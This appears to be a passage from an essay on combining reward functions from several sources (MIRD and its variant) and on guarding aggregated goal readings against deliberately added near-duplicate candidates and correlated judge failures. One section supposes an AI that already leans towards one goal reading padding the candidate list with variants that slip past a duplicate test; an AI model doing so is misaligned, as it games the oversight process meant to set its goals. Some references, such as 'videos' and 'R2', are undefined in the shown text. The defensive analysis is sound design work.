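1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, each of which has probability b of following the first reward function and otherwise follows the second.
3. Find a single reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeat from the start.

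If the two parameters of the Beta distribution are equal, each source supplies half the behaviour on average. Because the method mixes behaviours and not raw scores, a source can't easily dominate just because its reward values are larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen, with a reward of 1 for toast and between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. A cautious agent should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. The toast reward dominated the cake reward least often under MIRD and a variant of it, although the agent sometimes did nothing at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that, measured by the true reward, following any reward function MIRD produces is at least as good as following the worse of the two sources.

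The experiments had only two sources, each with a parameter of 0.5, but we can work out what adding a copy would do. If a third source is identical to the toast source and all three have equal parameters, cake's average share of the behaviour falls from ½ to ⅓. If cake instead keeps its 0.5 and the two toast sources get 0.25 each, cake's share has exactly the same distribution as before the copy was added. Dividing a parameter works here as dividing a credence did in the weighted bargain.

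The variant, MIRD-IF, allows for errors in individual features by taking the value of each feature from either source. If the sources disagree about ten features, this gives 1,024 combinations, many of which may lead to the same behaviour. In one kitchen test, the sources valued cake, toast and pasta at (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). The four combinations include (0, 0, 1), which favours pasta, though neither source does. Including it is a sensible precaution if both sources are partly wrong. But if each combination had one vote, pasta would get as many outright first-place votes as cake, simply because of how the program built the list.

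### Variants that someone adds on purpose

Random seeds and shared training data can produce near-duplicates by accident, but someone who wants videos to win might deliberately write ones that get past a test for duplicates. That could be a contractor who supplies candidate readings, or the AI itself if it already leans towards R2 when it writes the list. I know of no experiment on this with goal readings.

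A limit on average correlation would be weak protection. Hossain and colleagues deliberately introduced failures into their panels. When most judges failed on the same items, the measured correlation rose, and it helped to discount agreement between judges whose errors were correlated. When the failures were concentrated in a smaller group, the correlation could fall while the majority's decisions got worse, and it helped to count only the support from outside the suspect group. No fixed rule they tested was best for both patterns, so they used a small set of trusted answers to choose between rules.

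Requiring every pair of candidates to differ isn't enough either. Benoit and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions about n items, there can be 2n − 1 candidates where no two agree on more than half the items and none is right on more than half. With 1,000 test items, a proposer could submit up to 1,999 candidates that all pass a strict diversity test but do no better than guessing.

A simpler defence is to give each proposer a fixed total weight, however many candidates they submit. Nobody then has to detect the variants, because adding more only splits the proposer's weight into smaller parts. This fails if one proposer can pose as several, and it doesn't help when a single AI writes the whole list. The designers could ask several AI systems for candidates and give each system equal weight, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that systems from different companies would still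 make many of the same mistakes.
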